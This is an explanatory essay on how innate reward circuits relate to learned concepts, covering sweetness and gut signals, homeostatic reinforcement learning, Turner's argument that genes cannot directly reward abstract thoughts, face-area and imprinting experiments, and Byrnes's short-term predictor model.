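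Pain can cause learning as well as reflexes. A mouse that receives a shock after a tone learns to freeze when it hears the tone. Burke and colleagues found that when the time between shocks was tripled, mice needed a third as many pairings of tone and shock to learn this, much as with sugar.

A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk supports Byrnes's division with a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if genes specify those areas in detail, while the cortex learns. The evidence is indirect, though, since a region could have many cell types for reasons unrelated to reward.

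Neuroscientists disagree about how sharp the boundary is. Many think the cortex repeats much the same learning circuit throughout, while others emphasise that its areas differ in their cells and connections before any experience. The *Asterisk* essay accepts that this early structure contributes to what the cortex can do, and that the steering areas change somewhat during life.

Byrnes's scheme also resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution added newer layers on top of a reptilian core. But he rejects that history, arguing that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. His central claim, that innate circuits train a much larger learner, could still be true even if some brain areas belong to both subsystems.

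### Sweetness and sugar

The tongue detects sweetness immediately, but the gut takes much longer to detect whether food contains usable energy. Researchers can separate the two with a device called an electronic oesophagus. Whenever an animal licks one liquid, a tube delivers another directly into its stomach, so it can taste unsweetened water while its gut receives sugar. Peter Dayan's *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) discusses this work and concludes that the gut's assessment influences how much animals go on to consume more than taste does.

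Sucralose, a sweetener that provides no nourishment, also activates dopamine neurons. One team found that it triggered as much dopamine release as sugar in the ventral striatum, but not in the dorsal striatum above it. Researchers disagree about how signals from the gut reach the dopamine system. One group traced them through the right branch of the vagus nerve to the dorsal striatum. Another traced them through the left branch to dopamine neurons that mainly supply the ventral striatum.

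Dayan's explanation begins with a distinction that the psychologist Kent Berridge drew between "liking" and "wanting". Liking is the pleasure of a taste, which researchers measure in animals from movements of the face and mouth. Wanting is the pull that makes an animal pursue the food. Dayan proposes that liking is an early guess at a food's long-run worth, which later evidence from the gut can correct. He adds the guess to the prediction error, leaving out the discount for simplicity:

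δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Here φ (phi) is the benefit still expected from the taste, and r is the benefit the gut eventually signals. A sweet taste raises φ from 0 to 1, which gives an immediate boost of 1. When digestion ends, φ falls back to 0, which subtracts 1. With sugar, a reward of 1 from the gut cancels the subtraction. With sucralose, nothing cancels the subtraction, and the resulting error of −1 gradually spreads back to earlier states, as the value of the monkey's fruit tree did.

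Engineers call this method potential-based shaping, and with it the learner would no longer get stuck on Marklund and colleagues' stepping stone. If φ were 5 there and 0 elsewhere, the learner would gain 5 on arriving, gain nothing for staying, and lose 5 on leaving. The guess speeds up learning but cannot change which course of action is best in the end.

Dayan simulated three flavours:

| Flavour | Sweetness (φ) | Nourishment (r) | Learned value |
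|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishing but not sweet | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly and ends high |
| Sweet but not nourishing | 2 | 0 | Rises quickly, then falls to 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nourishing | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays up |

Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared all three in this way. Real animals also have a harder task than the simulated learner, because they must work out which food caused which effect in the gut. When experimenters gave animals nourishing and non-nourishing pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often failed to match each pellet to its effect. Similar confusion might help explain why people keep enjoying diet drinks, which they often have with food, though his simulation does not test this.

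An animal's liking for a taste can also change. An animal that falls ill after eating may come to dislike the food's taste even if the food was harmless. But learning whether a food is nourishing usually changes how much an animal likes the taste much less than it changes how much the animal wants the food. A person could therefore still find a sweetener pleasant after coming to want it less.

The gut's signal is slower and more accurate than taste, but it is also a proxy. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose, and the liver can turn it into fat, yet it produces little of the gut signal that makes animals want a food.

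### Rewards that depend on the body's needs

A drink of water is more rewarding to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, developed by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, builds this into the definition of reward. Homeostasis is the process of keeping internal conditions, such as temperature and body water, close to a healthy level, or set point. The reward for an event is the amount by which it brings the body closer to its set points:

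r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Hₜ is the body's state before the event, Hₜ₊₁ is its state afterwards, and D is the distance from the set points. Suppose an animal needs water and energy, and D is the straight-line distance on a graph with one axis for each. An animal 3 units short of water and 4 units short of energy is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from its set points.

| Animal's state before drinking 3 units of water | D before | D after | Reward |
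|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of water | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 units short of water and 4 short of energy | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Short of nothing | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Hunger reduces the reward for drinking in this example, and drinking too much is punishing. Other distance functions make the first sip more rewarding than the last. If D is the shortage raised to the power 1.5, an animal 4 units short of water gets a reward of 8 − 5.2 = 2.8 from its first unit and 1 from its fourth.

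The formula has the same form as Dayan's shaping term, with φ equal to −D. Without discounting, an animal that moves from a distance of 5 to 0 receives a total reward of 5, whether that takes a minute or a week. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, maximising reward is equivalent to minimising discounted deviation from the set point. In one of their simulations, an agent that heard a bell before each exposure to cold learned to start shivering when the bell rang.

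*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the evidence for the theory. Neurons that track the body's state send signals to the brain's dopamine areas, and hunger and thirst alter dopamine responses. Perhaps the best evidence comes from a 2022 study of thirst by Grove and colleagues, who identified a pathway from the hypothalamus that carries information about fluid balance to dopamine neurons. They separated the effects of a drink in the mouth from its effects after absorption, and showed that mice can learn to prefer fluids according to how well they rehydrate the body.

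These findings support the idea that a change inside the body can act as a reward, but they don't show that the brain calculates any particular D. Yoshida and colleagues, who include one of the theory's originators, suggest that the theory might also cover money and social contact. That extension seems much weaker to me because, if a theorist can propose a set point for anything a person pursues, the formula can describe the pursuit without explaining where the set point came from.

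### How simple are innate rewards?

Sweetness comes close to the idea of a simple reward circuit that responds to something the senses can observe. Thirst also fits if we count signals from inside the body as sensory. But the same sensation can be more or less rewarding depending on what the body lacks. The taste of salt, for example, is more rewarding to a rat that is short of sodium. The rule that computes reward must therefore include the animal's needs as well as the stimulus.

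Each circuit also seems simpler than all of them taken together. *Asterisk* describes about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in the fruit fly, which respond to different combinations of internal state and outside cues. Each kind sends signals to a different part of the fly's main learning centre. Describing even an insect's reward signals as a single number leaves out much of this variety.

A young songbird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note moves closer to or further from the memorised song, but these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The bird's genes could not have specified the particular song it heard, so this training signal depends on something the bird has learned.

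## Can genes make a thought rewarding?

A songbird's inherited wiring must somehow connect the song it has memorised to its reward circuitry. If human genes could produce a similar connection for the thought of a grandchild, planning the child's education could be as directly rewarding to a grandmother as eating fruit is to a monkey.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes almost certainly cannot reward a thought directly, because they cannot locate learned concepts in the brain. This claim is known as information inaccessibility.

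### Turner's argument

Turner starts by supposing that engineers want an AI system that values trees. They could let it learn what trees are and then reward it according to how many trees it believes exist. That would require a program that reads the system's beliefs about trees from the activity of its network. Nobody can write this program before training, because nobody knows yet which parts of the network will represent trees, or in what form.

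Turner thinks the same difficulty applies to genes. With death as the example, the argument runs as follows:

1. A newborn has no concept of death. People acquire it by learning.
2. The concept probably forms in the cortex, where the fine connections between neurons start out more or less random. The neurons that come to represent death therefore differ from one person to the next.
3. Genes specify a circuit without any information about where the concept will form, so they cannot connect the circuit to the right neurons.
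4. It follows that no inherited circuit becomes active when a person thinks about death and stays quiet otherwise. Without one, genes cannot directly make the thought frightening or rewarding.

The size of the genome gives the second step some support. Its three billion base pairs hold about six billion bits, and an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), so genes cannot specify the strength of every connection. But a detector for one important thought might need only a small part of the genome, if the thought always involved the same neurons.

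The same reasoning applies to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's status. Turner accepts that genes influence all these thoughts, because genes help build the whole brain. Engineers likewise shape a trained network by choosing its data and learning algorithm, but they can't tell from those choices which activity in the network represents a tree.

Sensory neurons, by contrast, are in predictable places, so Turner grants that genes could connect a cute-face detector to the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, and that this detector could trigger a reward. It is unclear whether people have such a detector. Babies' faces attract more attention than adults', but *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (2024) notes that the effect seems to vary with the baby's race, which suggests that experience contributes.

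Turner also puts his argument as a trilemma, in which at least one of these statements must be true:

- It is possible to solve the problem of locating learned concepts in an AI system, and the genome has already solved its own version.
- The genome solves the problem in a way that AI engineers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly reach the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

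He favours the last. He first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 4%, and raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz regarded the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate. Daniel Lehrman replied that it grows out of movements the embryo makes inside the egg, and that calling it innate discourages people from studying how it develops. This seems a weak reason for the change, because Lehrman's point is about how behaviour develops and has little bearing on whether an inherited circuit could connect to a concept.

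### Do concepts form in predictable places?

Turner's argument depends on the same concept forming in different places in different brains. He considers the possibility, however, that all brains learn to recognise edges first, then shapes, then people, with each new concept forming in a typical position relative to the last. An inherited circuit could then monitor the usual position of the concept of a person. Turner replies that brain areas develop very different functions in people born blind, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else. The circuit would be monitoring the wrong place, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

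Researchers can use faces to test both the claim about learning and the claim about location, because several areas of the cortex respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, and these areas are in much the same place in everyone. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) hand-raised three macaques while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, fur-covered surrogates and several play sessions a day, and could hear and smell other monkeys. But they saw no faces for their first three months and very few after that.

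Four normally raised monkeys had clear face areas by 200 days of age. The three face-deprived monkeys did not develop normal ones, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes formed in the usual places. A later review, *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, adds that the face areas never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys began to see faces. Nobody has found face areas in newborn monkeys, so although innate areas could have been lost through disuse, the simpler reading is that the cortex has to learn about faces. This supports the first step of Turner's argument.

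If face areas are learned, something else must explain why they form in the same place each time. Arcaro and colleagues point out that a newborn monkey's visual cortex already contains a map of the retina. Monkeys tend to look straight at faces, so faces mostly activate the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze, and the connections there become specialised for faces. Scenes fill the edges of the visual field, so scene areas form in the parts of the map that represent them.

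This can't be the whole explanation in humans. Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, scanned people blind from birth, who had never had a centre of gaze, while they handled 3D-printed faces and other objects. An area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded most to the faces, as it does in sighted people. MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* reports that there were 15 blind participants and that the area showed no general preference for curved objects.

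The best predictor of the area's location was its pattern of connections with the rest of the brain. A computer model trained on sighted people's patterns could predict where the face responses would be in blind people, and vice versa. The senior researcher, Nancy Kanwisher, suggests that some of these connections are present at birth and help determine what the area does. However, the team inferred the connections from correlated activity, which a lifetime of experience could have shaped.

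One experiment found that face areas need visual experience and the other found that they don't. This may be because the blind participants had touched faces and heard people speak, whereas the monkeys could see but hadn't seen faces. Inherited connections might determine roughly where the brain processes faces, while experience determines whether that area becomes selective for them. In *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex after restoring sight*, Rączy, Linke and colleagues (2025) studied people born with cataracts that surgeons later removed. Their visual cortex was much less selective for faces than normal, but its selectivity for scenes was indistinguishable from normal. Early sight therefore seems to matter for visual responses to faces, even if it isn't needed to determine where the brain processes them.

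Turner's reply about blindness now looks too strong, at least for faces. His argument depends on locations being unpredictable, so predictable locations weaken it, whether they result from learning or inheritance. If faces reliably activate one part of the cortex, genes could in principle connect a reward circuit to that part.

Such a connection would still be crude. Even a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and the face area responds to strangers as well as to one's children. Steven Byrnes relies on a similar argument when he divides the brain into Learning and Steering Subsystems. He accepts that the concept of death might form within a millimetre of the same place in most people, but doubts that it uses the same individual neurons, because young children lack the concept and cultures understand death differently. A brain can learn all its concepts from scratch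 and still have an innate layout. Byrnes compares the cortex to an artificial network whose designers fix the large-scale wiring before training but leave the connection strengths random.

### Is there an innate face detector?

Newborns provide some of the best evidence for the simple detectors that Turner allows for. Within minutes of birth, babies prefer to look at three dark shapes arranged like two eyes above a mouth. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face have a similar preference, and *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) concludes that the mechanism behind it is innate.

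Psychologists disagree about what this mechanism detects. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a model in which an innate detector outside the cortex responds specifically to the layout of a face. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes a more general preference for any pattern with more elements in its upper half, perhaps because the part of the retina that covers the upper visual field is more sensitive. One experiment found that newborns preferred such patterns whether or not they resembled faces. Turner's argument is compatible with either explanation, since both mechanisms would respond to simple arrangements of light and dark.

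The face-deprived monkeys seem to count against an innate preference. When Arcaro and colleagues showed them pictures, these monkeys looked more at hands than at faces, while normally raised monkeys did the opposite. But the deprived monkeys were at least 90 days old before they saw any faces. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that human babies prefer faces at birth and again later, but that most studies find no preference between one and three months of age. If monkeys develop similarly, the test may have come too late to detect an early preference. *Face processing in animal models* (2024) cites other experiments in which macaques raised without seeing faces still preferred them. Arcaro and colleagues dispute the best known of these because the preference was not statistically significant in the deprived animals.

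Researchers have also looked for the detector itself. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) proposed that it might be in the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain. Yu, Katz and colleagues then recorded from this area in two adult macaques as they viewed 150 images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects (*Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, 2023). Within 50 milliseconds, neurons there responded more to faces than to the other images, whereas face areas in the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds. That speed seemed to fit a detector that received its signals straight from the eye.

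To check this, the team temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. Nearly all visual responses in the superior colliculus disappeared, including the preference for faces, even though the superior colliculus also receives signals directly from the retina. A detector that depended on those direct signals should have kept working. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) measured a 98% reduction and found the same loss with moving, flickering and approaching shapes. The neurons still fired when the monkeys moved their eyes, so the procedure had not disabled them. Silencing part of the primary visual cortex, where cortical visual processing begins, also greatly weakened the responses.

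So in adult monkeys, the fast response to faces depends on the cortex. Newborns could still have a detector that works directly from the retina, and Katz and colleagues suggest that the retinal connection may matter mainly during development. A detector that relies on the cortex also needn't depend on a learned concept of a face. Yu and colleagues modelled the primary visual cortex with simple filters that respond to edges of different sizes and orientations. A weighted combination of the filters' outputs distinguished faces from other objects about 80% of the time, roughly as well as the early responses they had recorded. According to Arcaro and colleagues, the primary visual cortex is already organised by position and orientation at birth, so genes might be able to connect a crude detector to it as well as to the retina. There are many stages of processing between a retinal signal and an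 abstract concept, and it isn't obvious at which stage signals stop appearing in predictable places.

### Concepts that predict signals from the body

A reviewer of Turner's post objects that the argument overlooks how the cortex learns. Circuits that control the body evolved before the cortex, and the cortex receives signals about their activity. The reviewer argues that the brain forms many of its concepts partly to predict these signals, so the concepts are tied to the older circuits from the start and no inherited detector has to find them later.

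If a dog bites a child, the bite activates inherited circuits for pain and fear, which send signals to the cortex. As the cortex learns what precedes these signals, it forms a concept of a dangerous dog that already includes a connection to fear. The reviewer's example is an armed, dangerous-looking person. Just thinking about such a person can set off a fear response in the body.

Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen, but knew of no evidence that genes have meaningful access to abstract concepts. The gun example shows that a thought can activate an inherited fear response, but guns are too recent for human genes to contain a detector for them, so learning must have made the connection. That thoughts can become frightening or rewarding in this way is consistent with Turner's claim that genes cannot pick out a particular thought in advance. The objection is strongest for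 concepts that help to predict what will happen to the body, and a grandmother's idea of a university predicts very little about her own hunger, pain or warmth.

Experiments on faces provide some evidence that older circuits influence the cortex. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025), in *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*, found that silencing the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, made neurons in a cortical face area of monkeys less selective, mainly in their early responses. Richard Krauzlis suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face-detecting brain circuit* that the midbrain circuit may drive the development of face recognition in the cortex. The monkeys already knew what faces look like, so researchers still need to test whether the circuit also helps the cortex learn about faces.

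### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that Turner misunderstands how genes produce complex traits. Genes came to build hearts and spines because variants that built slightly better ones spread. This required no mechanism to examine a finished heart and copy its design back into DNA. Miller sees no reason why the same process couldn't produce a fear of death.

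Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, answers that their claim concerns development within a single lifetime. Evolution can favour people who avoid dying, but any circuit it uses to do so must work in a brain that has no concepts at birth. The comparison with the heart illustrates the difficulty. Nerves can reliably grow towards the heart because it forms in the same part of every body, but the location of a concept is the point in dispute.

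Miller also cites twin studies, which estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. In a 2015 analysis he cites, covering more than 14 million twin pairs, the average heritability of nearly 18,000 traits was 0.49. Political values have a heritability of about 0.4, and moral and religious values are heritable too. For several traits, heritability rises with age. Miller thinks it should fall if genes supply only a few basic rewards at birth and experience shapes everything else.

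These figures are good evidence against the view that upbringing alone determines people's values, but they don't show that genes encode the values directly. Voter turnout is heritable, for example, but genes could affect it indirectly, through differences in sociability or in how rewarding people find approval. An innate detector also might not show up in heritability figures. If everyone inherited the same circuit for recognising thoughts of death, it would produce no differences between people and so add nothing to heritability.

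Byrnes suggests a reason for the rise with age. A child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing may never encounter them if her upbringing is sheltered. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to find the ideas that suit her. Genetic differences in reward can therefore have larger effects later in life. Innate rewards can also change as the body matures, most obviously at puberty. Pope himself guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in people's values, and saw no conflict between this and information inaccessibility.

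Miller argues more broadly that animals reliably evolve to deal with predators, mates and offspring, so any limit on what genes can specify can't matter much in practice. Turner responds by imagining a frog that has learned that a certain undercurrent is dangerous, though the undercurrent produces no distinctive sight or sensation. Evolution might be unable to give frogs an innate fear of it. Biologists studying the frog would notice the many dangers it avoids by instinct and could easily overlook the one for which no instinct had evolved. The example is a fair warning about selective evidence, but it doesn't show that such gaps are common.

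### Difficult or impossible?

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Turner's title, which states that values are inaccessible to the genome. Directly specifying a circuit for an abstract concept looks very hard, and the evidence from faces and twins doesn't show that genes have done it for death or family. But the claim that genes have no access to learned concepts at all is much harder to defend, because face processing develops in a predictable part of the cortex and learned concepts can activate inherited fear circuits.

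Some of the disagreement comes from the word "directly". Ngo complained that what one person calls a roundabout method another might call direct specification. Turner's standard is strict, since he requires a circuit that is active when, and only when, a person thinks about death. A reward circuit connected to the face area would fail that test, because a stranger's face would also activate it. But a circuit that responded to the wrong thing half the time could still spread through natural selection if its effects on behaviour were useful on average, as those of the reward for sweetness were.

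The songbird's reward signal meets a looser standard of access. The bird always memorises a song that it hears while young. Because this kind of memory is so similar in every generation, a connection between it and the reward circuitry can evolve. A grandmother's plan for her grandchild's education combines ideas about schools, money and a time after her death. Her ancestors had no version of this plan, so selection could not have connected it to reward in the same way.

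## How could a simple detector become attached to a learned concept?

A gosling follows its mother within about a day of hatching, though its genes don't specify what she looks like. It learns her appearance and then stays close to her, a process biologists call filial imprinting. As with the songbird's memorised song, something inherited has become connected to something learned. Imprinting is useful for studying how such connections form because researchers can choose what a young bird sees and then measure its attachment.

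### What chicks and ducklings imprint on

Chicks have preferences before they have seen another bird. In *Filial Imprinting*, McCabe (2026) describes their attraction to a model of a jungle fowl, particularly its head and neck. The preference is crude, since they will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. They also approach things that move like animals. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* reports that movement and sound attract chicks most effectively.

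Learning is separate from the innate preference for hen-like objects, since a neurotoxin that impairs imprinting leaves that preference intact. According to the two-process theory, the preference brings the chick close to its mother, and the chick then learns her features. The chick needs no food reward to learn. McCabe's earlier review, *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019), notes that exposure to an object is enough. This learning happens during a sensitive period in the first days after hatching. Thyroid hormones help control the period, but injecting them cannot extend it beyond about ten days.

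Researchers measure imprinting with a preference score, the percentage of a chick's approach activity that it directs at the familiar object when a new one is also available. A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. Many experiments use a rotating red box and a rotating blue cylinder, both lit from inside. Fifteen minutes with one of them produces a preference that lasts at least two days, and an hour produces about the same score. When researchers showed chicks the other object the next day, their preference for the first one weakened, but it weakened less in chicks that had trained for an hour than in those that had trained for fifteen minutes.

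Training can also reverse a chick's initial preference. In one experiment McCabe reviews, chicks spent two hours with whichever object they had liked less, and their average score for it rose from 39.8 to 73.0. Sleep affects whether the learning lasts. Chicks that rested for six hours, starting five hours after training began, averaged 84.8. Chicks that were repeatedly disturbed during those hours and could rest only later averaged 56.2.

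With more exposure, chicks learn finer details. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, they preferred it to another. They also seem to combine different views of the same object. Chicks that saw two views of a model hen alternate rapidly later found it harder to tell the views apart than chicks that saw them alternate slowly.

Ducklings can even imprint on a relation between objects. Researchers exposed ducklings to a pair of objects that had either the same shape or different shapes, then offered them two pairs of new objects, one matching and one mismatched. The ducklings preferred the pair with the same relation as the one they had imprinted on. The same happened with colour. Because the test objects were new, the ducklings must have learned something about how the original objects were related. Their innate attraction to conspicuous objects had become attached to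 a feature far more abstract than the attraction itself required.

Chicks store some of what they learn in a part of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium. Removing it from both sides of the brain before training prevents imprinting. Researchers have also stimulated this area with electrical pulses, at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached a light flashing at the rate of the pulses they had received. Stimulating two visual areas instead did not have this effect. A pattern of activity in this part of the forebrain can apparently become attractive even if the chick has never seen anything that would normally cause it.

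This flexibility means that young birds can imprint on the wrong object. Goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on boots and boxes, and laboratory chicks imprint on plastic cylinders and computer monitors. But the starting preference still affects how strongly they attach. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that chicks form stronger preferences for objects they would have approached spontaneously.

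### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thinks imprinting shows how evolution got around information inaccessibility. Genes can build a crude detector that tends to be active at the same time as the neurons that come to represent the mother. This shared timing identifies those neurons, so the genes don't have to specify them in advance. Cannell calls this "correlation guided proxy matching".

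In a chick, it would work like this:

1. An inherited circuit fires when something large is moving nearby. In a normal nest, this is usually the mother.
2. Meanwhile, the learning parts of the brain form patterns of activity that represent the things around the chick, including its mother.
3. During the sensitive period, the brain finds the learned pattern whose activity correlates best with the detector's.
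4. That pattern becomes connected to the behaviour the detector used to control, such as following.
5. The learned pattern takes over, and the detector loses its influence.

Suppose the detector fires at 40 of 100 moments during the sensitive period. With invented figures, the learned patterns might behave as follows.

| Learned pattern | Active while the detector fires (40 moments) | Active while the detector is silent (60 moments) | Correlation with the detector |
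|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 36 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Another chick | 20 | 15 | 0.26 |
| Straw | 38 | 57 | 0 |

Straw is present almost every time the detector fires, but it is just as common when the detector is silent, so its correlation with the detector is zero. The mother pattern has a much higher correlation, so it is selected. It is also more accurate than the detector used to select it, which fired four times without her, perhaps at a passing cow, and missed her four times when she stood still. Once the mother pattern controls the chick's behavior, the chick can ignore the cow and stay with a motionless hen.

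The detector only has to distinguish the mother from the other things a chick is likely to meet in its first days, so it can be much simpler than the concept it selects. But the method depends on those days being normal. When a reader asked whether genes can reliably locate learned concepts like this, Cannell replied that they do so reasonably well if the early environment is normal enough. He sees a chick imprinting on a person or a glider as the kind of error his account predicts.

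He extends the idea to sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy, where the evidence is much thinner. Studies of birds provide some support in the case of sexual attraction. Japanese quail prefer mates that look slightly different from the birds they grew up with, and in one experiment they preferred their first cousins. Domestic chickens have a similar preference, but not if researchers damage the imprinting area soon after hatching. So a memory formed in the nest can influence more than one inherited behaviour, and it doesn't have to make the familiar individual more attractive.

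Most of the difficulty is in step 3. A brain has an enormous number of patterns to compare, and the detector's mistakes could lead it to the wrong one. Cannell compares the problem to training an accurate cat detector on photographs labelled by a poor one. He suggests that the cortex helps because it has already learned which patterns recur in the world, so the brain can favour a pattern that fits the labels and corresponds to a real kind of thing. This is plausible, but he doesn't specify an algorithm.

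### Short-term predictors

Steven Byrnes has a more explicit proposal for how the matching could work. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes a "short-term predictor", a small learning circuit with three kinds of connection:

- The context is the information available to the circuit, such as which concepts are active in the cortex.
- The output is the circuit's prediction of an innate reaction, such as a racing heart.
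- The supervisor is a signal from the Steering Subsystem that indicates whether the reaction was appropriate.

The circuit compares its output with the supervisor and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. In the simplest version, each context signal cᵢ has a connection strength wᵢ, and the output is

y = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

After each comparison, every strength changes by

Δwᵢ = α(z − y)cᵢ

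where z is the supervisor signal and α is the learning rate. A connection changes only if its context signal was active. The arithmetic resembles the reward prediction error, but the circuit predicts a particular reaction instead of the total reward still to come, and a brain could contain many such circuits with different supervisors.

Byrnes's main example is a fear of spiders. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to something that looks and moves roughly like a spider, and triggers a jittery feeling. Suppose α is 0.5 and the supervisor is 1 whenever the detector fires. When a child sees a spider while her concept of a spider is active, the predictor's output for that concept rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 after a second spider and 0.875 after a third. Genes specified the detector, the predictor and the connection between them, but not which neurons would represent spiders. The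 child learned the concept and its association with the detector's signal.

Now someone tells the child there is a spider behind her. The detector does not respond, but the words activate her concept of a spider, and the predictor outputs 0.875. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem sometimes works in "defer-to-predictor mode", in which this output can trigger the reaction by itself. The child becomes jittery about a spider she has not seen. Just imagining a spider could have the same effect.

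This could also explain why shutting one's eyes does not cure the fear. In defer-to-predictor mode, the prediction causes the reaction it predicts, so the supervisor matches the predictor's output even when the spider is out of view. The error is therefore zero, and the child stays afraid. If the supervisor instead fell to 0 whenever the spider was out of view, the predictor's output would fade, as the value of the barren tree did.

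The predictor also has to learn about the right thing. A person might be daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of her vision. If the daydream were still active when the supervisor signal arrived, its connection would rise from 0 to 0.5, and she would start to feel jittery whenever she thought about Swift. Byrnes suggests that the detector prevents this by triggering an orienting reflex. Her eyes turn towards the spider, and involuntary attention forces her to think about what she sees. The daydream's context signal falls to zero, so the spider's connection changes instead of the daydream's.

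In Byrnes's example, the predictor's learning rate is zero unless the person is attending to what she can see. When she remembers or imagines something, the predictor still produces an output but does not learn from the experience. This is a second way to keep her fear of spiders from fading each time she thinks of them and none appears.

A learning rate of exactly zero is too strict. Therapists treat some fears by having patients repeatedly imagine what frightens them, and this could not change a predictor that never learned from imagination. A low rate would avoid the problem, and Byrnes presents the rule as a toy example. He is confident that brains contain short-term predictors, but he describes the ideas about attention as newer and does not know which chemical signals would adjust the learning rate.

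The anatomy is uncertain too. Byrnes thinks that the predictors are mostly in the amygdala and nearby areas, and that the visual detectors are in or near the superior colliculus. He argues that they are separate because they have different jobs. A learning circuit benefits from having many adjustable connections, but a detector that provides the supervisor signal has no such signal to guide changes to its own connections. However, visual responses in the superior colliculus of adult monkeys depend on the cortex, which weakens the case that it acts as an independent visual detector, at least in adults.

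### A lever that rats had learned to avoid

If a brain stored only one value for each cue, an animal would have to learn a new value for a bad cue before a change in its body's needs could make that cue attractive. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this with salt in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Their rats had never been short of sodium, so they had had no chance to learn that very salty liquid can be pleasant.

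A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then put a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

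The researchers then gave the rats an overnight drug treatment that made their brains respond as if their bodies lacked sodium. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. More than 80% also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the treatment had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

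The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards, and this time most of their reactions were positive. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. The researchers repeated the test several days later, after the rats' sodium levels had recovered. The rats' attraction to the lever had partly reversed, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime.

The prediction-error formula cannot produce this result if the lever has just one stored value. Suppose that value is −1 after training. When the lever first reappears, the value is still −1, so the rats should retreat. If the lever then appears without salt, the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value rises to −0.5, then to −0.25 on the next trial. It approaches zero but never becomes positive. Treating sodium shortage as a new state doesn't help much, because the lever's value in that state would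 either start at zero or carry over from the old state, and neither would make the rats rush towards the lever.

The rats had to learn that this particular lever predicted salt before it could attract them, but they did not have to learn that salt had become desirable. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction each time the animal encounters it, by combining what the animal has learned with its current state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* formalizes this idea and applies it to salt appetite and to drugs such as amphetamine.

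A short-term predictor could do the same if its supervisor were the taste of salt instead of reward. Suppose it has learned to output 0.95 when the salt lever appears. An innate circuit could multiply this by −1 when the body has enough sodium and by +1 when it has too little. The lever's value would switch from −0.95 to +0.95 without any change in what the rat had learned. Neither the genes nor the innate circuit would need any information about levers.

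But the result is also compatible with planning. A rat might expect the lever to bring salt, imagine the taste and judge that taste by what its body currently needs. Even then, something innate must have changed the judgment, because all the rat's memories of the taste were bad. The experiment supports an inherited link between sodium shortage and the value of salt, but it cannot identify the circuit that carries the prediction from the lever.

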